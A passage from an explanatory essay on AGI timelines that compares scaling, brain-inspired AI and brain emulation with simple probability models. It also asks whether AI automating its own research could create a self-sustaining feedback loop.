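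The past growth in compute also doesn't show how much compute AGI needs. Cotra's methods of estimating the training compute gave results seventeen orders of magnitude apart. If effective compute grew tenfold each year, going from the lowest estimate to the highest would take seventeen years. Genewein and colleagues also don't know how quickly extra compute will produce new abilities. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much compute as the last, exponential growth in compute produces only steady progress. They also think current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

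The trends are a good reason to think scaling is more likely than the other routes to produce AGI in the next few years. They don't show that scaling will reach AGI first, because the last requirement might be something that more compute doesn't supply.

### What several routes mean for the date

AGI arrives when the fastest route succeeds, so its date is the earliest of the routes' dates:

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃)

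If the routes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeds by a given year would be

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

where each p is one route's chance of success by then. As an illustration, give scaling a 50% chance by some year, brain-inspired AI 10% and emulation 1%. The total is 55%, so the two slower routes add only about five percentage points. Two routes with 50% each would give 75%.

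But the routes aren't independent. A war that stopped chip production in Taiwan would delay large training runs, and also the computers needed to process brain scans and run emulations. Suppose there is a 30% chance of some event that blocks two routes together, and that each route still has a 50% chance overall. Each must then have a 71% chance if the event doesn't happen, and the chance that at least one succeeds falls from 75% to 64%:

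0.7 × (1 − 0.286²) ≈ 0.64

A stall in scaling could help or hurt the other routes through its effect on funding. Some researchers and investors would switch to other methods, which would then progress faster. But investors might instead give up on AI altogether. AAAI notes that the field has been through several "winters" after promising too much, and another would probably hurt every route that depends on commercial funding.

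This makes the slower routes mainly a form of insurance. Their value depends on how likely they are to succeed if scaling has failed. Metaculus' 1% figure measures only their chance of arriving first.

### How progress on one route helps another

Machine learning already helps to map brains by tracing neurons, and a future system might remove the need for nearly all human proofreading. The Wellcome Trust estimates that this would cut the cost of mapping a mouse brain from billions of dollars to the $200 to $300 million needed for imaging.

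Imaging would then become the main obstacle, and software can do less about it. One microscope working at the speed of those that imaged the male fly would take about 46,000 years to image a mouse brain, which has a volume of roughly 500 cubic millimetres. Faster methods exist, but researchers would still have to build and run the machines. Better tracing also cannot recover molecular details that the images did not capture.

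Brain research could help AI in return. If a team trying to emulate the cortex worked out how connections between neurons change during learning, engineers could use that finding without waiting for a map of the brain's 86 billion neurons. Work on emulation might therefore lead to a brain-inspired AGI long before it produced an emulation. So far, though, neuroscience has contributed little to the methods behind recent progress in AI.

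Learned systems have also begun to work on the theory behind exact solvers. Genewein and colleagues include the claimed refutations of the exponential time hypothesis among the tasks that could become cheap for anyone to run. Exact checkers also help learned systems by supplying reliable rewards for training in mathematics. Most of the help currently comes from learned systems, partly because only they are general enough to work on all the other routes.

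### Can AI speed up its own development?

If AI could do AI research, it could advance every route. Anthropic said in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. In *Research acceleration*, from the same month, OpenAI said it had an "automated research intern" that could do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that more than half of the system's successful four- to eight-hour tasks had needed human intervention.

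These figures measure how much work AI does, which can differ a lot from how much faster research goes. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be 1.35 times as fast:

1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

There is little independent evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished conference papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, but they suggest that judging what counts as a good result is harder to automate than running the experiments.

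Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI to AI research was not yet self-sustaining. A simple model shows what that could mean. Suppose that an improvement in AI speeds up research enough to bring a second improvement k times as large, which brings a third k times as large as the second. If k is below 1, the total is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

times the original improvement. With k = 0.5, the feedback doubles the original gain and then dies away. At 1 or above, the gains continue until something else limits them. The companies' figures are compatible with a k below 1, because AI can take over a growing share of the work while people, chips and slow experiments still hold back the rest. But k could rise as that share grows.

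Genewein and colleagues discuss the extreme case, hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising. If AI took a year to double in ability and each later doubling took half as long as the one before, its ability would double infinitely many times within two years. They expect real limits to slow growth long before that, but say nobody knows where those limits lie for automated AI research.

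Automating research would probably help some routes more than others. An AI can test a new training method or a faster solver entirely on computers, whereas emulation also needs animals, tissue and microscopes. Automation could therefore speed up both scaling and emulation but widen scaling's lead. It could also blur the line between scaling and brain-inspired AI. If a scaled-up language model discovered Byrnes's missing algorithm, the first AGI might learn much as a brain does.
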